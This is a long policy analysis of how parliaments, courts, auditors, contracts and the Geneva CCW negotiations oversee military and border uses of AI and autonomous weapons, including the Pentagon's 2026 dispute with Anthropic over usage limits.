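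The Pentagon argues first that soldiers need protection now, since a base without a working interceptor is vulnerable even if a better-tested one will arrive next year. Supporters also argue that delay weakens deterrence, because rivals who see American forces falling behind may be more willing to attack. CSIS writes, "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Its researchers want American forces to gain experience with autonomy in their own exercises before the next war. The US government has also maintained since 2018 that automated targeting can hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

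Critics reply that weapons approved in haste can kill the people they were supposed to protect. Gallego's letter emphasises the danger to American soldiers and allies as well as civilians, and the Patriot shootdowns killed only allied and American airmen. Gallego also told NOTUS that removing people from decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Mary Wareham, who helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objects to the directive itself. She told Breaking Defense that it "is not a policy of self-restraint", because it helps the Pentagon develop autonomous weapons and does nothing to stop them from spreading.

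Which side is right depends on how many deaths the delay would cause and how many the review would prevent. Suppose an interceptor would save two lives a month, and a full review would take six months. The delay would lead to 12 deaths. If the review had a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise bring down an airliner with 150 people on board, it would save an average of 15 lives, a net gain of three. A two-week review would lead to only one death. If it had half the chance of finding the fault, it would save an average of 7.5 lives, a net gain of 6.5. The faster review would therefore be better, although it would be more likely to miss the fault.

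For a loitering munition that nobody needs until a war begins, the full review is better if six more months of testing causes no deaths in peacetime, because it saves an average of 15 lives instead of 7.5. The weapon could also deter a war that would have killed thousands, but nobody can say how much six months would change that chance. The case for fielding weapons quickly is therefore strongest for defensive weapons against a present threat, and the directive already exempts many of those from the senior review.

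There is also little evidence that the senior review causes the delays. As of 2019 it had not applied to any weapon, although it may have discouraged some projects. In his memorandum, Hegseth blamed radio permits, safety paperwork and software approvals, which the Pentagon can speed up without changing Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon also wants to loosen the senior review, it should be able to name a weapon that the review has delayed.

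## What parliaments, courts and auditors can see

If the Pentagon named a weapon that its senior review had delayed, someone outside the Pentagon would have to check the claim. Outsiders can hold an army or a border agency to account only if they can find out what it is doing, question the people in charge, refuse money or consent, and impose consequences such as dismissal or damages. The table compares five bodies.

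| Body | Know | Question | Refuse money or consent | Impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Much, including secret reports to some committees | Yes, by subpoena if necessary | Yes | Can impeach, but rarely does |
| German Bundestag | Large arms contracts and missions abroad | Yes | Yes | Can replace the chancellor |
| House of Lords committee | What ministers and witnesses disclose | Yes | No | No |
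| GAO, which audits for Congress | Most agency records | Yes | No | No |
| Courts | What the parties can obtain as evidence | Yes, once somebody sues | Can block an unlawful decision | Damages, orders or convictions |

Congress has all four powers but has used them sparingly here. It could deny funds for autonomous weapons or for particular military uses of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). As of April, Congress had passed no law on how the Pentagon uses these models.

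### What the European rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some information about AI systems available before they harm anyone, but not if the systems are military. Article 2(3) excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses it, so a private contractor working only for an army is exempt too. The Act's preamble justifies this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by international law, which it describes as a better framework for lethal force. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to software that a company sells for both battlefields and border patrols.

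The EU AI Act classes software that detects, recognises or identifies people in border control as high-risk, unless it only verifies travel documents. High-risk systems need risk management, accuracy testing, logs and human oversight, and a public authority must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. Software that sorts job applications is registered in the public section of the EU database, but border agencies and police forces register their border-control systems in a section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can read.

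When a system makes a biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watch list, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can drop this requirement for policing and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for high-risk systems in law enforcement and border control is 2 December 2027. Another law firm, Cobalt, says the date was moved because the technical standards and the Commission's guidelines were not ready. The Act's general start date did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so cameras already installed on the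 Evros could stay outside these rules for years.

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" completely. States also need not apply the treaty to national security activities, but they must still respect human rights law and their own democratic institutions. According to the treaty's explanatory report, ordinary police work remains within the treaty's scope unless national security is at stake.

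The European Convention on Human Rights still applies under all of these exemptions, so a court could still rule against a state as it did in *Glukhin*. But that judgment came years after the arrest. The exemptions remove the earlier duties to assess, document and register a system, through which an outsider would learn that it exists.

### One drone with three users

Suppose that in 2028 an army in the EU buys a camera drone with software that detects people and vehicles. The manufacturer sells it only for defence. The army later lends it to border guards, who then lend it to the police.

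| Use | AI Act | Other rules | Who outside can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army looks for enemy troops | Excluded | Law of armed conflict in wartime; human rights law; weapons review if the drone helps to select targets | Parliament, through the defence budget |
| Border guards look for people crossing | High-risk | Data protection law and the right to private life | The supervisor, through the non-public register |
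| Police follow a demonstration | Possibly not high-risk | Police data protection rules, private life and freedom of assembly | The data protection authority, if it asks |
| Police add live facial recognition | Banned, with narrow exceptions | The same rules, plus a national law that permits it | The court or independent authority that must approve it |

Under the Act's preamble, whoever uses a military system for a civilian purpose must make sure it complies with the Act. The border guards would therefore need test results and technical documents that the Act did not require the manufacturer to prepare. They could refuse the loan, but they would be tempted to accept an idle army drone when the border is busy. An army that expects to lend its drones should demand these documents in the purchase contract.

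A government could also argue that the guards are protecting national security, especially if Belarus is steering migrants towards the border. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (2020) that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. That case concerned telephone and internet data, and the AI Act's exemption is worded differently, so the argument might still succeed. A judge would consider the argument only if somebody outside the government knew about the drone.

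The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes software that assesses evidence or predicts reoffending, but not software that only detects human shapes. Detecting people over a town square may therefore involve fewer legal duties than detecting them over a forest on the border. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to find certain victims, prevent an attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Following peaceful demonstrators fits none of these purposes. The ban on other uses has applied since February 2025.

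### Parliamentary inquiries in Britain, Germany and the EU

A House of Lords committee investigated AI in weapons for most of 2023 and concluded in its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that the government had not kept its promise in practice to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". The committee asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons, human control throughout a weapon's life, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. It also wanted ministers to give Parliament enough information early enough to influence policy, and warned them not to use secrecy to avoid scrutiny.

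The government replied in February 2024, declining to adopt a definition and promising that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment than the committee wanted. Later that year the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI, so outsiders could at least compare a project with a written standard. The inquiry may have encouraged publication, although the ministry was already working on the rules. The committee could not force the government to act, and it ceased to exist once it had reported.

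German members of parliament had more power because they controlled the budget. In 2018 the Bundestag approved the lease of Israeli Heron TP drones, which can carry missiles, but postponed the decision on arming them. The defence ministry held public debates in 2020 and recommended arming them. Supporters argued that a drone already watching over a patrol could protect it within seconds, while a fighter jet might take many minutes to arrive. Opponents feared that armed drones would make governments readier to use force, lead to killings far from any battlefield, and prepare the way for autonomous weapons.

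In December 2020 Germany's Social Democrats, the junior partner in the governing coalition, refused to agree to arming the drones, and their defence spokesman resigned in protest. The next coalition agreed to arm them on conditions, and rejected extrajudicial killings and lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control. The Bundestag's budget committee approved 140 missiles in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At the time, the ministry had to submit every purchase above €25 million to the committee.

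The German debate took four years, and German soldiers left Afghanistan in 2021 without armed drones of their own. Supporters of armed drones can fairly object to that. But the debate also forced the government to state publicly what it would not use the drones for. A later parliament could hold ministers to those political promises, though no court could enforce them.

In October 2022 the European Parliament used its budget powers against the border agency Frontex, refusing to sign off its accounts for 2020. EU anti-fraud investigators had already looked into how the agency handled reports of illegal returns at sea. The refusal embarrassed Frontex but did not recover any money, and the agency's director had already resigned in April.

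### Assessments, inventories and audits at the US border

American border agencies publish more about their technology than armies do. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess the effects on privacy before using many systems that collect information about identifiable people, and normally to publish the result. CBP has published assessments of its surveillance towers and its aircraft. But the agency writes these assessments itself, and outsiders can rarely enforce the requirement. When the privacy group EPIC sued over missing assessments in two unrelated cases, a federal appeals court held in 2017 and 2019 that the group had no right to bring the claim.

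Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI. The Department of Homeland Security listed 158 active uses in December 2024 and judged that 39 of them could affect people's safety or rights. These lists are accurate only if officials classify their own software correctly. GAO found in 2024 that one of the department's two listed cybersecurity uses was not AI.

The military does not have to publish an inventory of its AI programs. A program that picks out people in tower video should therefore appear in a public inventory if CBP runs it, but can remain secret if the military task force runs it on the same stretch of border.

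Audits go deeper because GAO's staff can examine records and interview officials. But GAO cannot punish an agency that ignores its findings, which helps to explain how CBP could go 15 years without properly measuring the benefits of its surveillance technology. Audits have more effect when Congress ties money to them. For 2007, Congress withheld $950 million from SBInet, the "virtual fence", until its appropriations committees approved a spending plan that GAO had reviewed. GAO's repeated criticism gave the government good grounds to cancel the project in 2011, after it had spent about $1 billion.

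The 2025 budget law funds the new towers without requiring an approved baseline, so CBP has little financial reason to finish one. The department cut almost all the staff of its civil rights office in March 2025, so people who live near a tower now have fewer places to complain.

### Courts and secret evidence

A court can impose consequences only if it agrees to decide the case. In August 2012 an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. Their family sued in the United States. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed the case because it considered the choice of targets a political question for the president and Congress. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required dismissal, but called congressional oversight "a joke". If judges leave the oversight of strikes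 to Congress and Congress does little, there is little outside check on the executive.

Members of the family also sued Germany, because the United States used a relay station at its Ramstein air base to control drones. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only if there is a sufficient link to Germany and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The court did not find such a danger. The ruling could still matter for shared sensor networks on NATO's eastern flank, since a state that supplies part of a network might in an extreme case have a duty to protect people abroad who are endangered by its use.

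Commercial secrecy can also block oversight. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, asked for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an AI "lie detector" for travellers. In 2021 the EU's General Court gave him access to some of them but let the EU withhold much of the rest to protect the commercial interests of the companies involved. He lost his appeal in 2023. The Intercept had somewhat more success in the United States, where it sued for and obtained records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

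### What procurement hides

The supplier often knows more about a system than the army that bought it. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, Toh and Ayoub (2026) call the result a "triple black box". Even the makers of an AI model may not be able to explain what it does. National security rules keep the military's use of it secret, and the company protects how it built the model as a trade secret.

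They trace much of the problem to how the Pentagon buys. Since 1962, contractors have had to certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep prices fair. Congress has raised the threshold for this duty from $100,000 to $10 million per contract and exempts commercial products and firms new to defence work. The Pentagon has bought software licences for Maven as a commercial product, although the system's buyers need features that few civilian customers want, such as handling classified data.

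The Pentagon also increasingly relies on "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that Congress first allowed in 1989 for experimental work. They are exempt from many of the usual competition and pricing rules, and let companies keep more of their intellectual property. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. About half go to groups of companies, and the records do not always show every member or how the members divide the money.

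Supporters of these methods argue that paperwork deters small firms with good ideas, and that the Pentagon should not wait years for software that will soon be out of date. Toh and Ayoub reply that most of the money in these agreements has gone to large, established defence companies. Their evidence on testing is more troubling than their evidence on price. In 2022 a Pentagon innovation office reviewed the worksheets in which suppliers described how they met its ethical guidelines. Some suppliers had left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and the office concluded that it was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". It removed the guidelines from its website in 2025. Hegseth has since halved the staff of the Pentagon's main testing office, which oversees 268 weapons systems.

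An army that lacks the right to inspect its own software cannot answer a parliament's questions about it, even if ministers want it to. Toh and Ayoub therefore urge the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs for audits.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the dispute with Anthropic, the supplier itself tried to set limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In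 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company said existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. It acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

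Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. On this account, the disagreement was mainly about who decides. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier could hold a veto over the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, stresses the uncertainty that commanders face when a supplier of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army with many suppliers could end up with a different set of rules from each.

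Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

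The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond first, and had misused the first of the two laws. In her view the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose a boycott. She noted that the day after finalising the label, the Pentagon had emailed Anthropic to suggest that they were "very close" to a deal.

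On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court found "ample support" for the label. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him in the majority, had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Lin had already noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so unpredictability alone does not explain why it singled out Anthropic. The government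 also cited its loss of trust in the company.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from the contracts that the second law covers, but the wider boycott remains unlawful unless a higher court overturns Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The practical outcome may be settled before the courts decide, because as of September the Pentagon was poised to move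 all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Whether a contract can replace public law

Anthropic's restrictions would have been weak oversight even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Lin found that they were "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the military used Claude. It could refuse to sell, but it could not object to a breach it had not discovered. The two parties could also change the terms in private, and another supplier could offer the same service without them.

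"Any lawful use" has the opposite weakness, because it gives no more protection than the law does. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons after senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Surveillance law also has gaps. Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers, which may include Americans' movements. They argue that the Constitution should require a warrant for much of this material, but the government has bought such data without one. If a model combined millions of these records, the Pentagon might consider that lawful while Anthropic considered it mass surveillance.

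Only Congress can close that gap for every supplier. The dispute probably helped to put the issue on its agenda, and the Senate committee's draft defence bill would write some limits on autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those in several rival Democratic bills. Until a law passes, contract terms may be better than nothing when a supplier knows that its product is unreliable. A company that sells a classifier with a high error rate at dusk should be able to rule out its use at dusk, much as a manufacturer sets a maximum load for a crane. Limits on how far the state may watch its citizens are different, because citizens should be able to see and change them.

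### Secrecy and cleared committees

Militaries have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven's software recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. The software has probably improved since, but an enemy could exploit current figures. Without them, however, a member of parliament could not ask why the army wanted to rely on the software in winter.

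Governments can show such figures in confidence to a committee whose members and staff have security clearance. This lets elected people question officials without informing the enemy. It works less well when the committee finds something wrong. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the US intelligence chief, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no. Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew this was false, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. The public learned the truth three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks. The committee had known for years about the bulk collection of phone records, but Congress ended it only after the leaks, in 2015.

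Committees with security clearance therefore need material they can make public. Toh and Ayoub suggest unclassified summaries of the Pentagon's AI inventories, covering how the military uses each system, whether it has tested the system adequately and which contractors are involved. The table below extends that idea.

| Information | Public | Cleared committee |
|---|---|---|
| That a type of system exists, its purpose and its supplier | Yes, unless its existence is itself a sensitive secret | Yes |
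| Whether it passed its legal review and tests | Yes | Yes, with the reasons |
| Number of waivers, failures and civilian deaths | Yes | Yes, with each case |
| Error rates in snow, darkness or jamming | Not while the version is in use | Yes |
| Intelligence sources and the details of countermeasures | No | Only when an inquiry needs them |
| Suppliers' trade secrets | No | Yes, if they affect safety |

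The last row matters because a supplier's wish to keep its methods from competitors does not justify withholding them from a committee bound to secrecy. Error rates lose most of their value to an enemy once the army has replaced the software, so a government could publish them when it retires a version. Voters would then learn, a few years late, whether ministers had described the system accurately.

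## International negotiations on autonomous weapons

Parliaments and courts can check only their own country's weapons, so governments have been discussing common rules in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting the rules, but did not decide whether they would be legally binding.

### How the Geneva talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with 128 parties. Its rules about particular weapons are mostly in five protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

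Under the consensus rule, a state can stop others from adopting rules that it would never have to follow. Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then decline to join. But once most countries have accepted a ban, even states that haven't joined face political consequences for using the weapon, and a widely accepted rule can eventually become customary law. Supporters of consensus reply that rules matter most if the countries that build these weapons accept them.

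The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). This is nearly right, since the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened the rules on mines in 1996, and their last protocol, from 2003, mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

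Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the current talks to a decision in 2013, which led to three informal meetings and then a formal expert group. In 2023 the parties asked that group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. An instrument can be a treaty or a political statement, so states that opposed a treaty could still take part.

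### What the expert group drafted

The group's drafts would prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit the use of others. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would have barred states from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the law of armed conflict. States could have kept a few for training and developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy them afterwards. The July 2026 draft also prohibited using a weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit. For other autonomous weapons, it required human judgement and control, and testing in realistic conditions.

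Much of the detail was cut in the final session. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries forced out several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. According to a fuller summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, they also removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, and a passage on ethics. The changes took about 15 hours behind closed doors. The two countries' delegations had about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

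The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. A week later, Austria's delegate supported part of the account at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" at the last minute by a few delegations.

The adopted elements still include a definition, prohibitions based on existing law, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the elements also require that people can understand a weapon's expected effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring reliability, because an army could understand that its munition misidentifies buses as military trucks in snow. The general rules on attacks would still limit how the army could use it.

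France listed several gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings. The United States also named the review of modified weapons as an unresolved issue.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC proposes stricter rules in three parts:

- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose users cannot sufficiently foresee or explain their effects;
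- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- limits on all the others, covering their targets, how long and where they may operate, and how people supervise them.

A munition that kept learning in flight would probably fall under the first ban. For the second ban, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) suggested prohibiting weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words closely follow the definition in the mine-ban treaty. A munition that searches for tanks would remain legal, even though tanks have crews, because its profile describes a vehicle. A munition that searches for motorcycles would be harder to classify, since the rider makes up much of the shape and heat that its sensors detect.

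The ICRC doubts that any autonomous weapon could attack people in realistic combat without a serious risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An army could answer that soldiers are lawful targets and that artillery can't detect surrender either. That reply is more persuasive when the weapon searches one known trench for two minutes than when it searches a whole district for hours.

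The ICRC also wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, radars and warships. It illustrates the danger with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A sensor that recognises the bus cannot detect which group is on board. The December 2025 draft contained this limit, but the July draft did not. The ICRC still considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

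### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda. The larger question was the expert group's next mandate. In October, 50 states led by Ireland had called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). At the conference, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

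Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. By Friday afternoon the text referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. This became a "protocol", and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The account appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and much of the negotiation took place in a closed room.

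The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, so making it binding under the CCW will require consensus again.

The word "elaborate" is probably less damaging than campaigners fear. In 1998 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention against organised crime, which produced a binding treaty two years later. Unlike that committee, the Geneva group does not know whether it is writing a convention, so any state that dislikes the draft can argue in 2028 that it was never meant to be law.

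The Guardian wrote that the treaty talks had collapsed, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss statement alongside a much gloomier news report. The Swiss assessment has some merit because the new mandate is for an instrument, rather than only elements of one as before.

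### Who wanted what

The United States favours voluntary norms and wants each state to apply existing law through its own controls, but at a September meeting its delegate proposed a multi-year mandate, more meetings each year, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how.

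Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol and wanted states to negotiate it within a year. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the agreed mandate "watered-down".

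The most common figure for the treaty's supporters comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline overstates their support, because JURIST reports that the 98 were "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty. A state that is open to a treaty may also accept not having one. In September, for example, France said the new mandate could be for negotiations but that it would work towards any mandate that commanded consensus.

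An earlier, narrower count in August found that more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Because some supporters were outside the CCW, it may be wrong to treat the 98 as a share of the 128 parties.

### Whether existing law is enough

The argument that states need no new treaty runs roughly as follows:

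1. The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones.
2. It already forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and attacks that cause excessive civilian harm.
3. A new ban would therefore either repeat existing law or prohibit weapons that armies could use lawfully.
4. Repetition adds nothing, and banning lawful weapons could cost soldiers' or civilians' lives.

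Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps. The third holds for parts of the draft, since a rule against attacking civilians with autonomous weapons only restates an existing duty. But it does not account for rules that make a general duty more precise. Existing law requires a commander to take feasible precautions, without specifying how long a munition may search or how predictable it must be. Two governments could read the same law and reach opposite conclusions about whether a munition may search over a city for six hours. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

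The US delegate partly conceded this in September, saying that the group needed to elaborate further how existing rules apply to these weapons and had run out of time to agree. If experts from many countries could not agree after three years, an officer planning an attack is unlikely to find the answer obvious. The United States can reply that a non-binding text could clarify the law just as well. That might work for governments that want to comply, but other states and courts could also enforce a binding rule.

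Specific rules are also easier to check. The general law already prohibited indiscriminate use of mines before 1997, but outsiders had to examine how an army had laid each minefield. Under a complete ban, a newly laid anti-personnel mine is enough to show a violation. However, a simple ban also covers some harmless uses.

India warned in September against stigmatising new technology and said that rules must keep pace with it. This is a good reason to avoid naming particular algorithms or sensors in the rules, but a weaker objection to limits on where a weapon may search and what it may attack, because those limits would make sense whatever software the weapon used. The case for new law is strongest for such limits and for weapons that target people, and weakest for clauses that repeat what every army must already do.

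### Other routes

States that want rules sooner could look outside the expert group. The table compares the main possibilities.

| Route | Can one state block it? | What it obliges states to do |
|---|---|---|
| CCW mandate for 2027 and 2028 | It can block the resulting text | Nothing about their weapons |
| CCW protocol | Yes | Follow its rules, if they join |
| General Assembly resolution | No | Nothing, because it only recommends |
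| US-led Political Declaration | No, since each state chooses whether to endorse | Nothing in law |
| Summits on military AI | No, since each state chooses whether to endorse | Nothing in law |
| Treaty outside the CCW | No, if the negotiators allow voting | Follow its rules, if they join |

The UN General Assembly votes by majority. According to the ICRC, 164 states supported an early resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria and 43 co-sponsors had tabled. The later resolution 80/57 called on the CCW's parties to complete their draft and, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), included the phrase "with a view to future negotiation". The votes show how much support exists, but the resolutions do not require any state to change its weapons.

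But the Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later, and the treaty now binds the states that have joined it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same method if the Geneva talks fail in 2028, or ask the Assembly to start negotiations sooner.

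The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it. They promise to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their service lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, including decision-support software that a CCW protocol might miss. But it only sets out what states "should" do and is not legally binding.

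Also in 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, with the first in The Hague. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "blueprint for action" that about 60 states supported, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final statement, but the United States and China did not. The summits can spread good practice among willing governments, but voluntary texts have not kept the support of the largest military powers.

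The mine ban shows how a treaty outside the CCW could work. After the CCW produced only limited rules on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban, and they finished it within about a year. Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

Such a treaty could bind dozens of countries to clear rules and make the weapons less acceptable everywhere, but it would not bind the leading producers. Its members might also leave when they felt threatened, as five European states have left the mine ban. Autonomous weapons are harder to identify than mines because a software update can turn a drone that needs human approval for each target into one that doesn't. Inspectors would have to examine code and settings, which armies guard closely.

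Not all 98 states would necessarily follow, either. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks outside the CCW, and South Korea and India also opposed splitting them. Panama suggested using Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. But the conference must adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the CCW itself, by consensus, so a state could probably still veto the final text.

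### What a treaty could leave out at the border

A CCW protocol would apply mainly in armed conflict. Under a 2001 amendment, the CCW covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but not riots or isolated acts of violence. Rules on using autonomous weapons would therefore not normally apply to a sentry gun at a peaceful border, even one that fired at every person it detected.

Rules on making and transferring weapons could help, because they take effect before any war begins. The December draft would have barred states from acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully in war. But like an Article 36 review, that rule would not have stopped an army from buying a sentry gun that was lawful in war and later lending it to a border force.

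The ICRC's proposed ban would close much of this gap by prohibiting states from developing or using autonomous weapons against people "in all circumstances". The ICRC warned in August that such weapons could spread to law enforcement, where they would probably violate human rights law. The ban might still need to mention policing explicitly, since a government could argue that a CCW protocol cannot apply more widely than the CCW itself. A separate treaty would avoid that argument. The mine ban treaty, for example, applies "under any circumstances", so border police in member states may not lay anti-personnel mines either.

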